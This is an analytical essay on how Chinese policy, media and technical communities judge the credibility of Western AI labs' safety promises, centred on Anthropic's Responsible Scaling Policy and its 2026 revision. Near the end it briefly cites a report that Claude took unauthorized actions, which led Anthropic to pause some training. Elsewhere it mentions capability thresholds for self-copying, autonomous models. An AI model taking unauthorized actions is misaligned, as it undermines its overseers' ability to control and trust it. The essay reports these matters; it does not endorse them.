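# How Chinese Policy and Technical Communities Read Western AI Labs' Safety Governance

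## Western labs' safety rules and their Chinese commentators

A small number of Western companies, known as frontier labs, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These labs use boards, trusts, written policies, tests and outside audits to limit their own conduct for the sake of safety, and these arrangements are together called safety governance. Much of it is voluntary rather than required by law, and some of it has run into difficulty publicly. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023, but he returned within days, and Anthropic rewrote its main safety policy in February 2026.

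Chinese officials, scholars, journalists and engineers have watched Western AI labs closely. Chinese companies compete with these labs, and Chinese diplomats may one day have to decide how far to trust their promises. The question is whether the labs' structures look, from China, like credible commitments or the products of unstable businesses. A commitment is credible when others have reason to believe it because breaking it would be difficult, visible or damaging to the lab. The answer therefore depends largely on what each lab has promised and who can withdraw the promise.

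### What the labs have promised, and who can change it

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and its oldest safeguard is that a nonprofit still controls the business. Under the restructuring completed in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public mission alongside shareholders' returns). The hope is that a charity's board, which owes investors nothing, will overrule managers when profit and safety conflict. Nearly the same people sat on both boards at the start, which weakens the separation. The directors can revise the structure, as they did in 2025, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware have a say, and they negotiated conditions before allowing the restructuring.

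Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but no charity controls it. On a transparency page last updated in July 2026, Anthropic describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and come from fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. The trustees can elect members of the board and, over time, appoint a majority of it. The design Anthropic announced in 2023 allows a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

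Written safety policies tie a developer's safeguards to what its models can do. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. The company tests a model for dangerous capabilities, and if the model crosses a threshold, the company must strengthen security and tighten limits on the model's release. The thresholds now cover chemical and biological weapons production, misaligned systems (AI whose aims differ from what its developers intended) in high-stakes settings, and automated research in key fields, including AI. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are of the same type.

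Companies can change the safety policies they write for themselves. Anthropic calls its RSP voluntary and expects it to evolve. The RSP sets out what the company regards as best practice, even where the law requires less. In December 2025, Anthropic added a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and other regulations. Readers abroad can easily confuse the two documents. The difference matters for credibility because Anthropic is legally required to have the compliance framework but can drop the RSP whenever it wishes.

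Outside evaluators test models so that a lab is not the only one assessing its own work. Anthropic names the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and METR, an independent nonprofit, as evaluators. It also publishes risk reports every three to six months and opens them to external review. An evaluator can embarrass a lab by publishing bad results, but none of these three can forbid a release on its own authority, and the lab decides how much access to give them. Governments can also change the remit of their own institutes, as the US did when it renamed and redirected its AI safety institute in 2025. From Beijing's perspective, two of the three "outside" evaluators are part of Western governments, including that of the US, China's chief rival.

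Labs have also made pledges to governments. Anthropic lists several, including the G7's Hiroshima Process code of conduct and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit. Governments and companies agreed on the texts, but each company decides how to carry out its pledges and cannot be taken to court for abandoning them. China is not a member of the G7 and took no part in drafting the Hiroshima code.

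Across all five instruments, only directors, shareholders or Western officials have the power to amend or enforce. No Chinese party can require a lab to keep its promises, so Chinese observers can only watch what the labs do and infer the rest. The promises still have some force, because a lab's employees, customers and regulators would see it drop a published policy.

### Who is speaking, and for whom

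The people who make such inferences work under very different constraints, and their statements are evidence of different things. Foreign coverage often reports these inferences as what "China" thinks.

Ministries have the least freedom because what they publish is the official line. A statement from the foreign ministry or the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, is good evidence of what the government wants other governments to hear and what lower bodies may safely repeat, but weak evidence of what officials privately think of a subject such as Anthropic's trust. Their silence on such a subject would not mean much either. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, describes the global framework that Beijing promotes as based on sovereignty, state control and cooperation between states, with limited attention to nongovernmental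 actors. Officials who start from that framework have little reason to treat a company's internal trust as governance.

Party-state media, meaning outlets run by the Communist Party or the government, come next. People's Daily is the newspaper of the party's Central Committee, and Science and Technology Daily belongs to the science ministry. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (Liang and Hu, 2026) is a typical Science and Technology Daily commentary. It responds to a policy paper in which Anthropic urged Washington to do more to slow China's AI development. Liang and Hu found the paper's timing inexplicable and, as their headline indicates, attributed the paper to anxiety. They published in English, so the piece is mainly evidence of a message meant for foreigners.

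These papers publish analysis as well as polemic. In February 2025, People's Daily ran an article on autonomous weapons in which the scholar Zhu Qichao asked whether a malfunctioning AI system should bear responsibility itself or count as a tool in human hands. *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*, a survey of Chinese commentary by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, takes the publication of such pieces as a sign that decision-makers regard the matter as open. That is a sensible rule of thumb, but it relies on an outsider's sense of how the paper's editors choose what to publish.

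Tsinghua in Beijing and Fudan in Shanghai are state universities led by party committees. Policy scholars at their institutes advise the government and must respect its line, but they also publish research and meet foreign colleagues. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, for example, spoke in April 2026 on a panel about existential risk from AI that US senator Bernie Sanders hosted. These scholars' statements are evidence of the advice policymakers may be hearing, but that advice is not policy. Their outside interests also matter. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* profiles Zhang Bo, dean of Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who told a conference in 2022 that humans had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security products.

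The commercial technology press, including 36Kr, TMTPost and Huxiu, depends on readers and advertisers, and it has to censor what it publishes. *The party's AI* (2025), from the Australian security think tank ASPI, describes a market in AI-enabled censorship tools that makes it cheaper for companies to comply with the state's mandates. But having to omit material does not oblige these outlets to take a side, and they seem to have room to choose their position on American companies' internal rules.

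Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had trained models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning that AI labs were gambling with people's lives. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company's head of alignment science replied that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet. In *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic* (2026), published a week later, the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网) relayed more of Coxon's criticism from an American outlet, including the remark that Anthropic's leaders are too wary of both the Chinese and the US governments and do not believe negotiation is possible. Phoenix could have used the remark as propaganda, but it passed it on without comment and gave the last word to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who argued that if the company moved too slowly,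 the wrong people would end up in control of the technology.

Syndication makes this press coverage easy to overcount. *AI的吹哨人* (2026) is an essay on the same resignation by the pseudonymous WeChat author 肚腩说. Its full title is a question about what became of the alarm once the company had accepted the letter. Huxiu republished the essay from WeChat and the portal Sina republished it from Huxiu, all within four days, so a search will return one person's opinion from three respectable outlets.

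Guancha, a Shanghai site with a nationalist readership, publishes columns that disagree about Anthropic, so they are better read individually than as the site's position. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another. That same week, it fell out with the Pentagon over military use of its models. ChinaTalk found that two Guancha columns interpreted these events differently. Guanxin argued that Anthropic was itself guilty of the kind of theft it alleged. Xinzhi Observatory argued that Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's real fear was powerful AI without constraints in anyone's hands, and that Anthropic had opposed both Washington and Chinese firms for that reason.

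That disagreement bears on a larger claim in the Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US*. The paper gathered social, official and semi-official media commentary on the Pentagon dispute and concluded that it showed how China's political apparatus wanted to frame the affair at home. That conclusion is fair for party-state outlets, but the material does not support it for the whole collection, which includes a sympathetic account of Amodei's principles on a nationalist website that the apparatus probably did not want.

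Researchers at Chinese labs know the technology and often know people at the American labs, but they do not speak for their employers. Irene Zhang (2026) reports in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* that when Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek attacked Anthropic in a blog post in September 2026, the company neither endorsed the post nor asked for its removal. Engineers may be franker in private, but outsiders then hear their views secondhand. Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* relays discussions from WeChat groups of leading engineers, product managers and investors, many of whom thought that an essay by Amodei on DeepSeek was not entirely wrong but left out inconvenient facts and was rather small-minded. Readers have to trust that one member of those groups, a self-described policy person, selected the comments fairly.

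Online forums are the least constrained of these sources. Nobody gives users of Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, or the social platform Xiaohongshu a line to follow on corporate governance. But the platforms remove some posts, and the people who write are the ones who care about the subject. Forum threads therefore show what people can say and the mood among engaged users, but not how many people agree.

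### Latitude and performance

Logogram makes a careful case that comments from experts who work inside this system can be informative. Prominent people in China generally avoid contradicting party guidelines, and they occasionally repeat a message on instruction. But where the top leadership has not yet reached a clear position, intellectuals have considerable room to comment on their own subject, and what they say gives some indication of what they think.

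The argument assumes that Chinese AI policy is unsettled, and two independent pieces of work support this. A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2025) traces the policy through cycles of control and growth since 2017, and finds that the rise of DeepSeek and a weak economy have made Beijing's next moves harder than ever to anticipate. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026), by a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines Chinese coverage of four Western essays on advanced AI and finds no coherent, state-led narrative on the subject.

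Chinese commentators can probably speak more freely on some topics than others. A professor runs little risk by saying that AI may escape human control or by calling Anthropic a hypocrite. Saying in public that Anthropic's fears about the Communist Party have some basis would be riskier. Because hostile remarks about Western labs carry little risk, they reveal less about the speaker, and a favourable remark, such as Xinzhi Observatory's, deserves extra weight.

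One objection is that these statements may be a performance. Logogram concedes that some experts probably talk about AI safety to place themselves in a global class of farsighted technologists, a suspicion that is stronger when their interest is recent and shallow. A harsher version of the objection is that the talk is meant to mislead foreigners into thinking that China is cautious. Logogram replies that most of the statements are in Chinese on local platforms, many of them from speeches to Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad, so they would be a very poor way to deceive foreigners.

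Americans also make this accusation against each other. Siegel (2026), in *US, China Psy-Op Accusations Signal Deep Distrust on AI Regulation*, reports that Elon Musk called Coxon's resignation post a psy-op, and that the White House adviser David Sacks took the absence of similar "doomer" groups in China as a sign that the American campaign was manufactured. Sacks was referring to organised groups. At least one individual Chinese scientist, Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the largest models.

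A scientist who addresses a Chinese-speaking audience is not performing for foreigners, but may still be performing for funders and officials at home. Spending is harder to fake than speech, and Logogram's profiles show that two men who say similar things about safety lead labs with different records on it. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, says that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, and his laboratory has one of China's largest and best groups of safety researchers. Huang has called for as much investment in dealing with risks as there is passion for development, but the Beijing academy has not been a major producer of safety research. Both labs are state-backed. Chinese commentators also compare what American companies say about safety with what they spend on it.

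### A thesis about motives

Zhang argues that many in China explain American conduct badly. Political analysts in Beijing read the same feeds, blogs and papers as their counterparts in Washington, then look to balance sheets and opinion polls to understand why American executives, technologists and politicians act as they do. Zhang argues that this method misses sincere belief and how bitterly Americans fight among themselves, but does not call it wrong. Zhang attributes these oversights to a habit of suspicion, dating back to the Maoist decades, that leads analysts to look for a coordinated plot against China.

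The main example is Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In Zhang's summary, Amodei prefers liberal democracy to authoritarianism and expects AI to multiply national power enormously, so he thinks democracies should stay ahead and China should not get the best chips. At a machine learning conference in Seoul in the summer of 2026, Zhang explained this reasoning to a Chinese attendee with years of experience around AI. The man was baffled and asked whether that was really the whole argument.

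Zhang gives a separate account of Chinese technologists, who grew up in an international profession and assumed that their American peers shared both their utopian hopes and their business sense. They are now furious to discover that some Americans see themselves as fighting a new Cold War. Zhang says these engineers have gone from seeing no ideology in the American labs to seeing only anti-Chinese ideology.

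This is the thesis of one observer, Zhang, who qualifies it by denying that ideology alone drives American AI policy or that Chinese thinkers lack convictions. Some Chinese commentary fits the thesis well. Gao Lingyun, a researcher quoted by the Atlantic Council on the Pentagon dispute, described national security as a political tool for making enterprises serve the government's interests, an explanation in which belief plays no part. Other commentary does not fit, because it treats belief as a motive. Xinzhi Observatory traced Amodei's position to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by reason how to do the most good, and to longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. TMTPost called Anthropic's people doomed idealists. These writers are columnists and technology journalists, not Beijing's political analysts, so their commentary limits the thesis more than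 it refutes it.

Not all American observers draw the line between belief and self-interest where Zhang does. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeff Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compares Anthropic's writing on China to religious dogma, which suggests excessive conviction, but he also accuses the company of using a sense of emergency for its own purposes. A company can believe a claim and also benefit from it, and outsiders may be unable to tell which motive is at work for years.

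Whether a lab acts from interest or conviction affects how credible its safety promises are. An analyst who sees only interests will expect a lab to keep a promise as long as doing so is profitable, while one who sees conviction can imagine the lab keeping it at a loss. But if Amodei's worry about dangerous AI is sincere, his wish to keep China behind presumably is too, and no change in the market will remove it. Chinese readers who came to share Zhang's view of Anthropic would therefore have more reason to believe its safety policy but less reason to expect its cooperation.

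### What translation and censorship remove

Most people outside China read this commentary through a few newsletters, whose writers select what seems striking and have opinions of their own. Ding, who wrote the attack on Anthropic's "dogma", is also one of the most widely read translators of Chinese writing on AI. Translation can also change the tone. The newsletter Sinocism published a Chinese commentary on Anthropic's planned stock market listing, translated by ChatGPT and edited by a human. In the English version, the company is "selling a story" about how AI will remake global productivity, which loses some of the contempt in the Chinese verb, 兜售, that suggests a hawker peddling wares.

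Censorship affects Western writing about AI that reaches China, and the best measure of this is an AI Frontiers study of 61 mainland sources on four essays: Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", "Superintelligence Strategy" by Dan Hendrycks and others, the scenario "AI 2027", and Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology". Competition between the United States and China is a central theme of all four, yet only 43% of the sources mentioned it. The share was 60% for "AI 2027" and 18% for Amodei's essay. One financial news service translated nearly all of Amodei's text but left out the paragraph that singled out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. A headhunting firm replaced "CCP" with "large state entities".

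The study attributes the gaps mostly to self-censorship by writers and editors, because the originals remain accessible in China and some outlets did discuss the awkward passages. Readers' preference for technology over geopolitics may also contribute. The self-censorship is uneven, however. ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek, and a Procurement IP Manifesto* found that some WeChat accounts had translated an interview with Amodei in full, including the discussion of export controls, which surprised the interviewer.

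These omissions complicate the study's most encouraging finding, that 85% of the sources took a neutral stance towards the essays. Neutral means that the writer took no position, so the figure measures faithful summary rather than agreement. Amodei also seemed milder than he is to readers who saw "The Adolescence of Technology" without its passages on China. The WeChat account AI Era, with millions of followers, called him "gentle and elegant" in January 2026. By September, Zhang was finding commenters on Zhihu and Xiaohongshu who called Anthropic "techno-fascist". Events in between account for part of that change, but it may also be partly because more people had by then read, or heard about, what the summaries left out.

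### Surveys

Polling could show how common each attitude is, but nobody appears to have published a survey on whether Chinese experts or the Chinese public trust Western labs' safety rules. The available surveys cover related topics.

*Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2025), the closest study in subject, reports parallel surveys in the United States and China on whom people trust to govern AI. Respondents in each country trusted their own government most and the rival government least, with technology firms, the European Union and research institutes in between. The category "tech firms" is too broad to show whether this ordering holds for American firms in particular. If it does, Chinese people would trust a Western lab less the closer it moved to the US government.

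For *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, Huang, Jia and Pan (2026) surveyed 405 adults in mainland China about AI products through an online panel between February and April 2025. Respondents had all recently used at least one Chinese and one foreign AI product, and the sample leaned towards students. On a five-point scale, they rated DeepSeek slightly above ChatGPT for competence and reliability (3.58 against 3.50) and more clearly above it for emotional trust (3.44 against 3.18).

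DeepSeek's advantage over ChatGPT was larger among respondents who had more trust in the Chinese government's handling of AI. The researchers measured this trust with items such as whether the government's AI policies are "genuinely implemented, not merely for show". Among respondents with low trust, DeepSeek had no advantage in perceived competence (3.36 against 3.38 for ChatGPT), while among those with high trust it led by 3.81 to 3.62. Its lead in emotional trust grew from 0.09 points in the low-trust group to 0.43 in the high-trust group. Opinions of a foreign model thus depended in part on opinions of the Chinese authorities, and something similar may well be true of opinions about foreign safety rules. However, people willing and able to get round the restrictions on ChatGPT are an unusual group, and respondents in China may not answer questions about trust in officials candidly, even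 anonymously.

General polls provide even less evidence of how people in China view the labs. Semafor's *China’s trust of AI is higher than the US’* (2025) reports an Edelman survey in which 54% of people in China embraced greater use of AI, against 17% in the United States. That doesn't show what they think of Anthropic's trustees. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* reports a poll about Chinese and American AI by Public First, a London consultancy, which surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries outside China.

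Researchers studying expert opinion have mostly relied on public statements. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, compiled published statements by technical and policy leaders and found people in both countries worried about AI that escapes human control. With such statements, it is hard to judge how freely people could speak and how far they were performing for an audience. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed specialists directly, drawing on 272 experts from around the world. Its regional breakdown covers 211 of them, including 17 from Asia, and does not list China separately.

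## What would make a lab's safety promise credible

Since the 1950s, economists and scholars of international relations have studied what makes promises credible between parties who distrust each other and cannot go to court. Beijing and a lab in San Francisco are in roughly that position. This research can help judge whether people in China have good reason to believe Western labs' safety promises, which is a separate question from whether they do believe them.

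### Commitment and sincerity

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who wrote on bargaining and nuclear strategy, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a promise influences other people only if they expect the promiser to keep it, even though the promiser may later prefer not to. One remedy is to give up some freedom in advance. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy has to believe it will fight. As a milder example from commercial law, Schelling pointed out that a company gains from its "right" to be sued, because nobody would lend money to a firm that could ignore its debts.

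Schelling's story of a kidnapper shows why a sincere promise may not be credible. The kidnapper has lost his nerve and wants to free his victim, but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim promises silence and may mean it, but nothing will enforce the promise after the release. Schelling's solution is for the victim to confess to a crime, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, who can then expose it if the victim talks. The threat of exposure makes the promise credible without changing the victim's intentions.

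Self-interested promises can be credible too. An airline maintains its engines partly because a crash could ruin it, and passengers can rely on that without knowing whether its directors are sincere. Credibility depends on what the promiser will have reason to do later, which may differ from what they sincerely intend now. A Chinese observer therefore needs to know more about Anthropic than whether Dario Amodei believes his own warnings, since chief executives leave and investors may not share their convictions.

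Observers who cannot see a lab's motives can still learn from what it gives up. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence asked why employers pay graduates more when they cannot observe ability directly. He answered that a degree is evidence of ability if able students find it easier to earn than others do, even if they learn nothing useful. More generally, an action is evidence of a quality when it is easier for people who have that quality than for people who only claim it.

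The political scientist James Fearon applied this idea to international crises in the 1990s and distinguished two ways a government can show resolve. It can sink costs by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next, or tie its hands by making a public threat that it would be humiliated to back down from. A lab sinks costs when it gives up a profitable release, and ties its hands when it publishes a safety policy that it would be embarrassed to break.

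### Four tests

This literature suggests judging a lab's promise by what the lab gives up to keep it, how hard it is to reverse, how easily outsiders can verify it, and whether it applies equally to friends and rivals. A promise meets the first test if keeping it requires a sacrifice that a less safety-minded lab would refuse to make. How hard a promise is to reverse depends on who can cancel it, how quickly, and what they would lose by doing so. Outsiders need to be able to verify it because a lab faces no penalty for a breach that nobody can detect.

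To be credible to Chinese observers, a safety promise has to apply equally across countries, a condition that comes more from their position than from bargaining theory. A lab could keep its word fully and still offer China nothing if its rule exempts allied governments or lapses whenever a foreign competitor catches up. Observers in countries the rule disfavours will also suspect that it has some purpose other than safety.

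### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much it matters whether a signal is hard to fake. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a Chinese analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a lab puts safety first and a 70% chance that it is strategic, meaning that it talks about safety when doing so benefits it. The lab then declares that safety comes first. A safety-first lab would declare this 90% of the time and a strategic one 80% of the time. Out of 1,000 such labs, 270 of the 300 safety-first ones and 560 of the 700 strategic ones would do so. The analyst should now put the chance that the lab puts safety first at 270 in 830, or about 33%.

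A real sacrifice, such as cancelling a profitable release, is more informative. If safety-first labs would make one 50% of the time and strategic labs 10% of the time, then by the same arithmetic, 150 of every 220 labs that made one would be safety-first, or about 68%.

| What the analyst sees | Probability if the lab is safety-first | Probability if the lab is strategic | Chance that the lab is safety-first (30% before) |
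|---|---|---|---|
| A declaration | 90% | 80% | 33% |
| A costly sacrifice | 50% | 10% | 68% |
| No sacrifice when one was due | 50% | 90% | 19% |
| A sacrifice that also brings a reward | 50% | 40% | 35% |

The last row matters because a lab can benefit financially from restraint. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose when it delayed its next model in November 2026. The rise does not reveal the company's motive. But if the market rewards restraint, an analyst has reason to expect a strategic lab to show it more often, and should treat it as weaker evidence that a lab's safety promise is sincere.

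Repeating a declaration adds little evidence, because a strategic lab that makes one will readily make nine more. An analyst who wrongly treated ten declarations as independent would go from 30% to 58%. The analyst's initial estimate also matters. Someone who began at 5% would reach only 21% after the sacrifice, so two analysts can reason correctly from the same event and still disagree about the lab.

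### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a good case for the four tests because the company made a definite promise and later withdrew it. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. It classed its models at the time as ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and act without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the procedures for the relevant level.

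Under the policy, staff would test a model for dangerous capabilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in method. They would set the tests to give early warning. If a model triggered a warning before the protections were ready, Anthropic would stop training while it worked out whether the danger was real. If it was, training would resume only after the company had defined the next level and put its containment measures in place.

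Judged by what it could cost the company, Anthropic's promise to pause was serious. Anthropic committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause, and in a footnote it ruled out using other companies' dangerous models to justify its own. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to a British government initiative, Anthropic called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect and described its protocols as unilateral.

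The promise offered weaker protection against reversal. The board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, provided that Anthropic published the change before it took effect. This constrained the company only to the extent that an amendment would embarrass it.

Verification also depended mostly on the company. According to its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It then lengthened the interval between tests to six months. Anthropic deserves credit for the disclosure, but outsiders knew of the lapses only because the company had reported them.

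A Chinese reader judging whether Anthropic's 2023 policy would apply equally would notice its exception for extreme emergencies. If, for example, a "rogue state" was developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic could envisage loosening its restrictions after consulting "governmental authorities". The policy did not name the governments, but a reader in Beijing could reasonably guess that Anthropic would consult the US government and wonder whether the "rogue state" was China.

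The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, that Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross a danger threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then press the US government to regulate. They conclude that this clause, which sat in a footnote, made every commitment in the policy conditional in principle. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by describing itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

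### The revision of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026, 29 months after the first version. It separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic committed to keeping its existing ASL-3 protections, but it moved the more demanding measures, including security strong enough to resist theft by most state-backed hackers, into its industry recommendations, which it said it could not commit to following alone.

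Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem, in which all parties would be better off if everyone held back, but any party that holds back alone loses. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. An executive told TIME, in remarks that Semafor relayed, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

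Williams and Freund report a further reason, which is that the old policy discouraged honesty about test results. Declaring a model dangerous could trigger ruinously expensive safeguards or a pause, so a company had an incentive not to do it. Two weeks before the revision, Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that crossing it was becoming harder to rule out and that its judgement was more subjective than it would like. A promise that is expensive to keep can therefore undermine verification if the company that made it also decides when it applies.

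In an appendix, Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a highly capable model (one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one) and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good protections, but Anthropic's own fall short. The appendix requires no delay if a rival is close behind and has weak protections or keeps them secret, which is when a race would be most dangerous.

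The appendix does not distinguish between American and Chinese competitors. A Chinese lab at the frontier could help bring Anthropic's duty to delay into force by publishing convincing evidence of its safeguards, or release Anthropic from that duty by publishing nothing. Anthropic goes a little further in its recommendations for the industry, where it calls on countries to harmonise their rules and says that developers under a credible common regime need not treat one another as threats to their models' security. Version 3.0 is therefore more even-handed on paper than the "rogue state" exception, but Anthropic alone would judge a Chinese lab's evidence, and the text sets out no procedure for submitting any.

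Verification improved somewhat. Anthropic's risk reports also cover internal models that pose significant extra risks, and the company must commission an outside review when a report on a highly capable model withholds important information. In April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. Williams and Freund welcome the reports but object that the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

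They began with a rather negative view of the revision but came to see it more favourably, because they decided that an honest statement of limits is better than a promise the company would not keep. They still see a loss, since a pause would have been "a credible signal" that Anthropic considered the risks serious and might have moved others to act, whereas a report that admits high risk and then justifies a release would not have the same effect. They also worry that the 11 other companies with similar policies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

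Other critics put more weight on the broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to act on it, but argues that people had relied on the old commitments and that future coordination between labs and governments will suffer. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong and says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. One of them, Evan Hubinger, had earlier scolded a critic for doubting that the conditions for a pause were clear. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to drop it, but that it should still answer for having made the promise.

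The anger of those who had relied on the policy suggests that it did constrain Anthropic to some degree. The reversal hurt the company's reputation, and Anthropic evidently judged that harm smaller than the harm of a possible pause. Some critics had never believed the promise. Heidy Khlaaf, in remarks carried by AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, said that the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself.

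After dropping the promise, Anthropic added a sentence in April 2026 clarifying that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. It later did so on a small scale, temporarily halting some training and cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). An observer can count this pause as evidence of Anthropic's priorities, but not as a commitment, since nothing obliges the company to pause again. Mowshowitz has set a higher bar, promising to admit error publicly if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost to itself.

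### Chinese reactions to the revision

Chinese writers seem to have rarely discussed the revision on its own. Some unnamed commentators in the Atlantic Council's survey cited it as evidence that state priorities always override company ethics. The timing encouraged this interpretation, because on the day the new policy took effect, the US defence secretary was pressing Anthropic to lift its limits on military use of its models. Outside China, Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* also linked the two stories and called the combination arguably chilling.

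The evidence for that link is thin. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove restrictions on how the military could use Claude, while the revision concerned when Anthropic would stop training its own models. Anthropic gave up the pause commitment but refused the Pentagon's demand. The revised policy was also long and came out with a new safety roadmap and risk report, so it is very unlikely to have been a response to that day's ultimatum. A better argument for the state's influence would start from Washington's failure to legislate. Anthropic said it could not hold back alone, and no American law required its competitors to hold back too.

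*Anthropic and the Trump Administration in Direct Confrontation*, by Yao and Li (2026) of Fudan University, dates from four days after Anthropic rewrote its main safety policy. The abstract describes Anthropic's safeguards as an important part of its reputation but does not mention the rewrite. For judging whether a lab's promises are credible, the rewrite was arguably the more informative event that week, because it showed how easily the company could withdraw a promise without a government ordering it to.

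### She Zongming's three conditions

The columnist She Zongming wrote about trust in September 2026, after Amodei had published an essay urging AI companies to slow down. The DoNews column is titled *AI是《九阴真经》，但Dario Amodei不是王重阳* ("AI is the Nine Yin Manual, but Dario Amodei is not Wang Chongyang"). The title refers to *The Legend of the Condor Heroes*, a martial-arts novel by Jin Yong that most Chinese readers know, in which fighters kill one another over a manual of supreme technique. Wang Chongyang, the head of one school, invites his four greatest rivals to a contest on Mount Hua, where the winner will keep the manual. He wins after seven days, then seals the book away and forbids his disciples to study it.

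She Zongming argues that Wang could do this because he met three conditions: his skill and conduct commanded general respect, he did not live by selling the manual, and every school accepted him as an arbiter. The columnist thinks Amodei falls well short of this standard, and explains the problem of money with a passage from the ancient philosopher Han Feizi. A carriage-maker hopes people will grow rich and a coffin-maker hopes they will die, but the carriage-maker is no kinder, since the coffin-maker cannot sell a coffin unless somebody dies. The columnist argues that Anthropic's commercial value likewise rises with fear of AI.

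Han Feizi, like Schelling, looks at what a person stands to gain rather than at their character. But his point supports a narrower conclusion than the column draws. A coffin-maker who profits from death can still credibly promise to build sound coffins if word of a bad one would ruin the business. It is reasonable to demand that an arbiter of other people's conduct have no financial interest, but a promise about one's own conduct is credible as long as breaking it would hurt whoever made it. The Responsible Scaling Policy was a promise about Anthropic's own conduct, while Amodei's essay asked other companies to hold back, so the column's stricter standard fits the essay better than the policy.

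Winning acceptance from all sides is also harder than applying a rule equally, because a lab can write an even-handed rule on its own but cannot make its rivals accept the lab as a judge. The column faults Amodei on both counts, for proposing coordination among democracies that leaves China out, and for supporting controls on chip exports to China while saying that any lasting global arrangement will need Chinese participation.

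None of the four tests covers respect. In the illustrative calculation, respect corresponds to the analyst's starting figure of 30%, which would rise if the lab had a record of keeping its promises and fall if it had withdrawn one. The three conditions leave out verification and difficulty of reversal because the other masters in the novel are content to rely on Wang's character, while the tests are meant for observers who lack that confidence.

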